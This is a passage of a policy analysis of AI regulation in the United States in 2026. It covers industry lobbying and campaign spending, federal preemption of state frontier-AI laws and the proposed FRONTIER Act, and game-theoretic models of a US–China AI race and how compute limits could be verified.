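Companies also supply expertise that legislators lack. The chief economist of CCIA, a tech trade association, estimated that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Few legislators' offices could check such a figure themselves.

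A third way companies influence AI law is by threatening to leave a state. When California was considering a safety bill in 2024, OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued in December 2026 that some services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult. Such threats are more believable for data centres than for AI models. A developer can build its next data centre in Texas, but if California's rules cover every model offered to Californians, the developer can avoid them only by giving up those customers.

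For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts what regulatory capture would look like in the United States and how companies might bring it about. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering attention towards some issues and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mostly about weak regulation, no regulation at all, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. Stigler, by contrast, expected industries to seek rules that keep out competitors.

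The study identifies the channels that informed people notice. It did not compare bills before and after companies intervened, so it cannot measure how much any channel changed a law. The interviews also took place before the fourth channel, campaign money, became important in AI policy.

### What the campaign money bought

Two funding networks built around super PACs dominated AI-related election spending in the 2026 midterms. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with the candidates it supports. Most of the figures below come from NDTV Profit.

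| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent donors | Investor Marc Andreessen; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Average spending per candidate | About $1.1 million | About $3.7 million |

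Leading the Future's higher win rate is weak evidence of its influence. Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50% chance. It should expect 42 winners (38 + 4) even if its money changes nothing. Suppose another group supports 17 candidates in even contests and raises each one's chance from 50% to 60%. It should expect only about 10 winners, but on average 1.7 of them will win because of its money. These numbers are invented, but the totals are close to the real ones, and Leading the Future did support many candidates in safe seats. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks largely withdrew from direct support in most general elections after fighting each other in the primaries.

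Money spent on a safe seat can still buy access to a legislator, because the donor is backing someone who will almost certainly win. But the candidates do not always do what the donor wants. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". The group also spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

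Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, the author of New York's frontier AI law, in June's Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. The group spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Since more was spent for Bores than against him, spending alone cannot explain his loss. Other legislators may still have learned from the race that writing such a law can attract millions of dollars of hostile advertising.

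Leading the Future also lost some of its support as a result. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman, who had already given $25 million, dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not donate again. The group had begun the campaign by announcing commitments of $140 million, far more than the spending reported after the election.

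Its network also failed in South Carolina. An allied super PAC, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million in the last weeks of the race backing Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to a Democrat who promised stronger protection for children online.

The two networks together spent about $117 million, less than Anthropic's revenue on one day of the third quarter. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election. AI companies could easily afford far more in 2028.

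Public First is not neutral either, because Anthropic helps fund it and stricter rules would bind Anthropic's rivals as well as Anthropic. With Public First involved, legislators now hear from AI companies on both sides, which makes it harder for either side to claim to speak for the whole industry.

### What voters wanted and what Congress can pass

Two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI will do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and note that voters approved more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. Earlier in the year, an Annenberg survey found that 65% of Americans, and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

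These answers show that AI is unpopular, but they are weaker evidence of what voters want done. Asking about AI and data centres together groups people with high electricity bills with people who fear losing control of machines. William Lawrence, a newly elected Michigan Democrat, opposed data centres and called for a pause in AI development, but most campaigns against data centres did not call for a pause. Democrats also won in places such as Texas during a strong year for their party, so AI cannot explain every result.

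Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats in January, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto by President Trump takes a two-thirds vote in each house. If everyone voted, Democrats would be 11 votes short in the Senate and up to 31 short in the House.

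An opponent of regulation can therefore succeed by persuading 41 senators or one president. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The small number of people needed to block a bill is a better reason to take the group's money seriously than its win rate, because a legislator's vote counts the same whether the seat was safe or narrowly won.

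Some obstacles in Congress have little to do with lobbyists. Some incoming committee leaders campaigned against a special committee on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, though Hakeem Jeffries, the expected House speaker, had not ruled one out. But more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly to AI incidents.

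States may act first. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more states. This makes preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, more valuable to opponents of regulation. Instead of having to defeat proposals in one state after another, they would need to win only in Washington, where it is easier to block a law than to pass one.

### From a moratorium to a federal floor

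Congress can preempt state law with a floor, which displaces only state rules weaker than the federal ones, or with a ceiling, which also displaces stricter ones.

The first major attempt at federal preemption, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a 2025 budget bill, included no federal rules. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Some of the senators who voted for removal wanted AI regulation, while others only objected to the federal government telling their states what to do.

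Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme from states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order directs federal officials but cannot repeal a state law, so the task force still has to persuade judges that each law it challenges conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

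The order sought one argument for such a conflict from the FTC, asking it for a policy statement on when federal law against deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. The theory is that a state rule against biased answers could force a developer to mislead its customers. But a policy statement only gives the agency's view, and judges can reject it.

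By June the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Colorado's attorney general had threatened to sue over the order, and attorneys general in 22 other states had also objected to federal pressure.

Colorado retreated from its 2024 AI law, rewriting it in 2026 before it took effect. The original law would have required companies to guard against discrimination when they use AI for decisions such as hiring, and the executive order criticised it by name. However, Colorado had already postponed the law in August 2025, four months before the order, because of objections from businesses and doubts in the state government. Federal pressure may have added to the law's problems, but it did not start them.

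A White House letter may have been enough to stop a frontier AI bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, proposed the bill, HB 286, which cleared a House committee with no votes against it. On 12 February the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia ran for the state Senate and beat the Republican incumbent by 69.5% to 30.5%. He plans to bring the bill back.

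The White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a more demanding one. Their 269-page draft combined federal safety rules with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful overall because it overrode so much state law. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, opposed the ban, warning that technology companies would use it in court against other state laws.

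The sponsors moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July. The bill narrowed the preemption to outside audits, incident reports, and the disclosure of catastrophic risks. But the new preemption clause would have lasted until Congress repealed it.

On 19 November, two weeks after the election, Trahan published a summary of a new version of the bill, which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal standard. Obernolte had not agreed to it. Preemption was what the industry stood to gain from the bill, so developers have much less reason to support a version that sets only a minimum standard. Trahan may have decided that she will not need their support in a House with a Democratic majority, but she would still need the votes of at least four Republican senators.

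### One state bill under a ceiling and a floor

Utah's HB 286 shows what the change would mean. It covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act. It placed its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year.

| Provision of HB 286 | Under the July bill (ceiling) | Under the November summary (floor) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Void | Valid where it protects the public more than the federal rule |
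| Report incidents to the state within 15 days | Void | Valid where it is stricter, for example because the federal deadline is longer |
| Publish a child protection plan for popular chatbots | Valid, because of an exception for laws protecting minors | Valid |
| Let whistleblowers sue | Probably valid, because this is not one of the three subjects | Valid |

Under a federal ceiling, Utah would keep the child protection plan and lose most of the catastrophic-risk rules. Under a federal floor, it could keep both, but a developer might dispute whether a state rule is more protective than the federal one. For example, if a state required a short report within three days and federal law required a detailed one within fifteen, a court would have to decide whether the state rule was more protective.

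The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. A court might read "new" as exempting laws already in force, such as California's. But the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets, which shows that the sponsors meant to block existing laws too.

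The July bill would have given large developers a year after enactment to publish a federal safety framework and hire an auditor, but its preemption clause had no such delay. California's requirement could therefore have lapsed months before the federal one began. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group led by Public First co-founder Brad Carson, adds that the market for licensed auditors would take years to set up.

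The bill would also leave a gap for smaller models. The federal duties apply only above 10²⁶ operations, but the preemption clause protects anyone who builds an AI model. If developers learned to build a dangerous model with less compute, neither the federal rules nor a state's rules on these three subjects would cover it. Officials could not close the gap themselves, because the bill would let them raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

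The case for one national standard is stronger for consumer rules, such as conflicting laws on age checks, than for rules on catastrophic risk. Schruers has a fair point that companies operating nationwide benefit from consistent rules, especially when states define the same product differently. But the three states' frontier laws have not diverged much. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the June draft largely shares their definitions of a frontier model and of catastrophic risk.

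### What states have passed and what they have rejected

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. No state requires a licence to train or release a frontier model, and none of these laws lets an official block a release simply because the model is too dangerous.

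Two bills came closer, but neither became law as passed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after opposition from OpenAI, Google, Meta and others. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to SB 53.

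Both governors had their own reasons, and neither case proves that companies dictated the result. Still, the same kind of provision failed in two states while disclosure requirements survived, as Stigler's theory would predict. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, says large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and third-party audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

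Large developers can accept these rules because they already do much of what the rules require. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi points out that the major developers already test their models before release and use outside testers. He doubts that mandatory tests or audits would have much effect unless a bad result has consequences. He also says that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 in addition to its own safety policy. If a company can satisfy the law with one document and operate under another, the public learns less from disclosure than it might appear.

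The fines are also small. The state laws cap a developer's total liability for an incident at $1 million to $3 million, according to *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $3 million of revenue in about 23 minutes. The federal proposals would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, about half a percent of Anthropic's daily revenue. A company might still comply to protect its reputation or avoid a lawsuit, but the fines alone would not change its plans.

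The FRONTIER Act would go further than any of the state laws in one respect, by letting the commerce secretary suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with fresh findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

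This power is much weaker than a licensing requirement, under which a developer must show that its model is safe before going ahead. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could go ahead until the government showed that the danger was imminent, which may be difficult if most of the evidence is inside the company. To address this, the bill would give licensed verification organisations continuous access to the largest developers' records. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on those grounds, so a president who wanted a broader slowdown would need a new law.

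### Whether these rules entrench the largest developers

Critics of frontier rules say that they protect the companies they regulate. One test is to compare the cost of compliance for a large developer with the cost for a smaller rival. The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

- A developer that has trained a model above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report for each new model it deploys, and must report critical incidents.
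- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, must also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also pay for continuous outside verification.

Suppose the framework and audit cost $5 million a year. That would add 1.5% to the costs of a company that only just counts as large, which spends about $333 million a year on AI. It would add 0.15% for a company that only just counts as very large, though continuous verification would raise that company's costs further. The smaller company would bear a heavier burden relative to its spending, but it could still afford the $5 million, and a start-up below the threshold would need neither the framework nor the audit. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who supports the bill,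 describes its targets as a "handful of companies" in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

On these numbers, disclosure and audits do little to entrench the leading AI companies, and the cost of compute keeps out far more competitors. SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, so it is too early to confirm this.

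Licensing would raise a more serious barrier. If an agency took three months to approve a model, an established developer could keep selling its current models while it waited. A new company with no other product and expenses of $50 million a month would have to raise another $150 million before it could sell anything. The agency could reduce this harm with firm deadlines and more staff, or by exempting models that are no more capable than those already on sale. Whether licensing entrenches the leading companies depends heavily on such details, which those companies' experts would help to write.

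### The White House accord and Amodei's proposal

On 29 September, five weeks before the election, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

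The accord's terms are roughly those of the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, without the fines. Companies could argue against legislation by saying they have already agreed to be audited. The accord could also make legislation easier to pass, because a company that has publicly accepted an auditor will find it awkward to call a law requiring one unworkable.

Anthropic has since asked for considerably more. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that preemption should be "surgical". The company would have let federal law override state law if the federal rules were at least as strict, and it wanted the government to be able to block risky models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, and he now thinks that a federal law should mainly be a floor. Diario TI's *Amodei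 pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in detail:

1. Frontier developers would assess the risks of a new model when they begin training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
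3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, much as supervisors do in banks.
4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, and an agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators would stop the training or deployment of models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

He also opposes weakening companies' existing liability for harm. The second and fifth principles would give regulators the power that governors removed in California and New York. The fourth would slow development by law, and its effect would grow as AI did more of the research. Suppose a developer takes 300 days to build each model and can do no useful work on the next one during a 90-day wait. The wait lengthens the cycle by 30%, to 390 days. If AI later cuts the work to 60 days, the same wait makes the cycle 150 days, two and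 a half times as long as the work alone. The real delay would be shorter, because the developer could keep working with its older models and use the new one for safety research.

Anthropic already applies a milder version to itself. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it bars a new model that advances the frontier from helping to build later ones for 14 days. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the training delay, which makes it better evidence of unilateral restraint than the pauses that followed the summer's break-ins.

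Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, charges that rules written for developers with large legal teams let incumbents "close the club behind them". The waiting period is a poor example of this, because it would apply to models much more capable than existing ones and so would hold back the leader more than a company trying to catch up. The fifth principle is more open to his objection, because Amodei does not say what the capability levels would be, and Anthropic would have considerable influence over an agency that had to set them.

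Le Pogam also complains that Amodei says a lot about making AI behave well but nothing about the officials who could shut it down. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring written reasons, a prompt hearing and notice to Congress, and by letting a court review any final order. But the commerce secretary would still make the decision, and would only have to consult the department's AI security official. House Democrats are investigating whether the current secretary's family held Nvidia investments that influenced his decisions on chip exports. An independent commission might be less exposed to such conflicts, although companies could still influence its members by supplying expertise.

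Other critics think Amodei's plan does too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Their bill would ban the product that the leading developers are spending the most to build, so it would unite companies that now fund opposing campaigns. Amodei's principles keep those companies divided, because Anthropic supports the principles and could still sell its models under them. A bill based on Amodei's principles therefore has a better chance of getting 60 votes in the Senate, though Trump would still have to sign it.

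## Why neither the United States nor China will slow first

The law that Amodei wants Congress to pass would require American developers to slow down, but not Chinese ones. President Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese leaders have little reason to hold back companies that are trying to catch up. The two governments face much the same choice as rival developers, except that nobody can fine them for racing, as a government can fine a developer.

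### The security dilemma and relative gains

Suppose the United States trains a model to find and repair flaws in its own computer networks. The same model could find flaws in Chinese networks. Chinese officials can't tell which use the Americans intend, so they build a similar model, and American officials then see a new threat. Both countries end up less secure, though neither meant to attack. This is a security dilemma, in which one state's effort to be safer makes a rival less safe, so both arm.

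The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Experts disagree about whether AI will help attackers more than defenders. But a general-purpose model can be used for both attack and defence, so a government learns little about its rival's intentions from its rival's models.

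A state may also refuse a deal that would benefit it if it expects its rival to benefit more, because the rival could later turn the difference into power. Another political scientist, Joseph Grieco, expressed this concern about relative gains in a formula:

U = V − k(R − V)

Suppose a state values a deal at its own gain minus k times the amount by which its rival gains more, where k measures how much the state minds that gap. If a joint slowdown is worth 10 to the United States and 6 to China, China values it at 6 − 4k. China therefore refuses if k is above 1.5, even though the deal would make it safer. It would accept terms worth 8 to each side at any value of k, because there would be no gap.

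Access to chips is the most obvious thing the United States could offer to even up the gains. But American officials kept chip export controls out of their talks with China in September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### A model of two states in a race

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause to make their systems safe. Their preprint comes from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe. The model has four parameters:

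- The capability gap (Δ) is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard in computing power, research and economic size.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, where second place is as good as first, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control (C) is the harm from an uncontrolled system, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. It falls on both states and can be greater than 1.
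- Uncertainty about the prize (σ) is meant to capture doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all.

In the formulas, one of the two states always wins, so the fourth parameter, σ, actually measures how often the less capable state wins by luck.

A racing state develops AI faster, but if it wins, its system causes a catastrophe with a probability of 15%. The figure is a judgement based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad. Depending on the parameters, the model has four possible outcomes:

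| Outcome | Frontrunner | Laggard | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Both fear a catastrophe too much to race |
| Preemption | Races | Races | Both fear the rival's victory more than a catastrophe |
| Trust | Pauses if it expects the laggard to | Pauses if it expects the frontrunner to | Both prefer a joint pause, but neither wants to pause alone |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The frontrunner can afford caution, and the laggard gambles on overtaking it |

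"Preemption" here has nothing to do with federal and state law. It includes the prisoner's dilemma, and Trust is a stag hunt.

### How a bigger prize removes the agreement

A state's average payoff in the model is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C],

where s is its own level of safety and r is its rival's. Safety is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

Take two equally capable states with σ = 0.1 and C = 1.2, so that losing control does slightly more harm than winning does good. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to about 82%. The formula then gives these payoffs for a state:

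| Winner's advantage | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

With a winner's advantage of 0.7, a state that expects its rival to pause gets 0.65 by pausing and 0.60 by racing, so an agreement to pause can last if each side is at least about 73% confident that the other will keep it. When the winner's advantage rises to 1, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, and the agreement collapses. The change happens at about 0.85. The technology is equally dangerous in both cases, and even when the advantage is 1, both states would prefer a joint pause to a joint race.

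Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on what they believe about these quantities. They think the perceived cost of losing control has risen since 2023, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. Some of their evidence is out of date, because in January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden executive order they mention.

The model also treats each state as one person making one decision. A president who faces an election in two years may care more about a stock market fall next month than about a catastrophe in ten years. In the model, a pause removes only the risk from development. One of the two states still wins afterwards, so the results are weak evidence about a permanent ban.

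### What each government says it wants

American leaders have described the winner's advantage as about as large as it could be. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said in Ireland after Amodei called for a slowdown, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". Aditya Sinha quotes both remarks in a column for The New Indian Express and points out that they amount to setting the winner's advantage at 1 in the Leuven model. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

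At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also said the technology had some bad elements and "we have to watch it". Most Americans would probably accept more caution than that. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

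China's government also wants to lead in AI. Its 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy, issued in August 2025, set targets for spreading AI through the economy.

China presents itself abroad as an advocate of shared rules for AI. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for equal rights for all countries to develop AI and opposed technological monopolies. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. These proposals would give China more say over international rules and weaken the case for American export controls, but they would not limit how fast China develops AI.

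In an editorial, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal in Amodei's essay an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from global AI governance (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). A newspaper editorial is not a negotiating position, and Xi has since told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. But the editorial shows how easily one country can see the other's safety proposal as hostile.

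A similar exchange took place in mid-November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The State Department has described the group as a way to reduce dependence that suppliers might use as leverage, and denied that it aims to isolate any country. In response, China's foreign ministry objected to "closed, exclusive groupings".

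### Why a freeze suits the leader

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind the United States. If both countries froze development today, both would be safer, but the United States would keep its lead for as long as the freeze lasted, and China would give up its chance to catch up. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

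The Leuven formulas illustrate how differently the two sides might see such a deal. If W = 1, σ = 0.1 and the frontrunner is 0.1 ahead, it has a 73% chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. The frontrunner then prefers a joint pause once the cost of losing control exceeds about 0.4, but the laggard prefers one only when the cost exceeds about 2.8, so two governments could agree completely about the danger and still disagree about whether to pause.

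A temporary slowdown by the United States alone might set it back less than many people fear. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind another to save energy. They train their models on American models' answers, which is called distillation, and copy methods that have already worked. Without this help, China would be about 13 to 14 months behind. If American developers held back new models for six more months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from them.

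Limits on compute might also delay progress less than they appear to. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute produces as much progress as a year's work. Halving compute would then cause a delay of log₁₀(2) × 12 months, or about 3.6 months. That is about half of the American lead, and China would close more of the gap if the limits lasted while its own supply of chips grew. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States does not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate. The argument is persuasive for a delay of a few months but weaker for a long pause, because Chinese developers would eventually catch up and could then continue at their own speed.

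Amodei hopes that slowing down will allow an extra year or two for safety work, but he thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. ChinaTalk estimates that lead at six or seven months. If that is right, gaining even one extra year would require Chinese cooperation or a longer lead.

### Whether a lead in models becomes lasting power

Amodei insists on the lead because he thinks a China with better AI could dominate democracies by force, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States needs capable AI to deter attacks, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. Even with a better model, a country has to source minerals, make parts, run factories and train soldiers before it can use drones in war, and China already makes most of the world's small civilian drones.

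Bauschard suggests asking what a lead would let one side do to the other. A higher score on a mathematics test may change nothing, but a system that could break into American weapons without American systems detecting or repelling it would matter a great deal. He also asks whether the advantage would last beyond the next release. A Chinese developer can now often match an American model within months.

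Cyberattacks are the best example for Amodei's side, because software needs no factories and a government can copy it thousands of times in a day. Self-improvement could also make a small lead grow. Suppose AI helps the leader make two months' progress every month while the follower makes one. After six months, a six-month lead becomes a year. This can happen only if the follower can't copy the leader's improvements, and so far Chinese developers have copied them well. But that record is a poor guide if AI systems begin to do most of the research inside a few American companies.

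The closest historical comparison is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 to 1949. During that time the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had few bombs at first, and its leaders were reluctant to use them. Still, the episode suggests that even being the only country with a terrible weapon doesn't automatically give it control over its rival.

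A lead of a few months in general-purpose models is therefore unlikely to produce lasting power by itself, but both countries will keep racing as long as they believe it will.

### Slowing down while widening the lead

Amodei wants to slow American development while restricting China's. He supports controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He expects Chinese projects to take the risks that careful American companies avoid. A longer lead would give those companies more time for safety work before they had to worry about losing.

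Sinha thinks this approach assumes Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races for the remaining opening. He objects that in the Leuven model the laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and a smaller supply of chips does not make it more afraid. The formulas support him, but they also support part of Amodei's case, as the following example shows, with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 1.2 as before.

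| | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a racing laggard beats a pausing leader | 62% | 18% |
| What the leader does | Races | Pauses |
| What the laggard does | Races | Races |
| Chance of a catastrophe | 15% | 2.7% |
| Cost of losing control at which the laggard would join a pause | 2.8 | 3.9 |

In this model, pausing alone is too risky for the leader when its lead is 0.1, but not when it is 0.3. At 0.3, the only remaining danger is that the laggard wins anyway (an 18% chance) and its system then fails (15% of those cases). So by widening the US lead, export controls make it easier for the United States to slow down alone but harder to persuade China to join in.

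A wider lead would probably have other effects, which the example leaves out. Controls give Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop their own chips, so the lead may later shrink. They may also convince Chinese leaders that losing would be even worse than they thought, and a state that expects to become much weaker has a reason to act early. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, that Beijing might act against Taiwan or attack American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI.

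Amodei could answer that China would keep racing even if the United States sold it every chip it wanted, and judging by China's own plans, that is probably true. His position is harder to defend if Washington wants China to accept binding limits, because China would have to agree to stop while American policy was designed to keep it behind. In his second essay, published in November, Amodei still wanted the United States to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

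### What one government could check about the other

If two states are in the Trust outcome, good verification can be enough to sustain a slowdown. Physical equipment is the easiest thing to verify. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations (the threshold in the FRONTIER Act) takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 32,000 chips running for 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, those chips draw 45 megawatts.

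A government can look for a site of that size without its rival's help. Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment and power lines, and heat from the buildings shows whether they are in use. Trade records and sales figures help the government estimate how many chips its rival has. With the rival's permission, inspectors could count the chips and put meters on the electricity supply.

A cheat could divide the training among ten 4.5-megawatt sites that would look like ordinary data centres. This would slow the training, because chips in different cities take longer to exchange data, but it might not prevent it. China could also use chips in other countries, so an agreement would have to cover computing rented abroad.

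Location checks do not show what the chips are doing, which is much harder to determine. One proposal is for chips to save occasional records of their work, which inspectors could compare with the training runs a developer had declared. Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If 1% of the chips did forbidden work, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. The records would have to be very hard to forge, and inspectors would need to know that no chips were missing from the list they sampled from.

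Better algorithms are even harder to limit, because satellites can't detect them and a researcher can memorize one and take it elsewhere. If new methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, then after two years a developer that obeys a fixed compute cap can build models that would once have taken eight times as much compute.

Amodei would like to limit how fast AI improves itself, which is harder to observe than the number of chips because an AI system may use very little compute to suggest a better training method. To find out how much of a developer's research is done by AI, an inspector would need access to its code, internal messages and experiments. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to have roughly this access in American companies. But neither government is likely to give it to the other's inspectors, who could steal the methods they came to inspect.

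### What nuclear treaties limited

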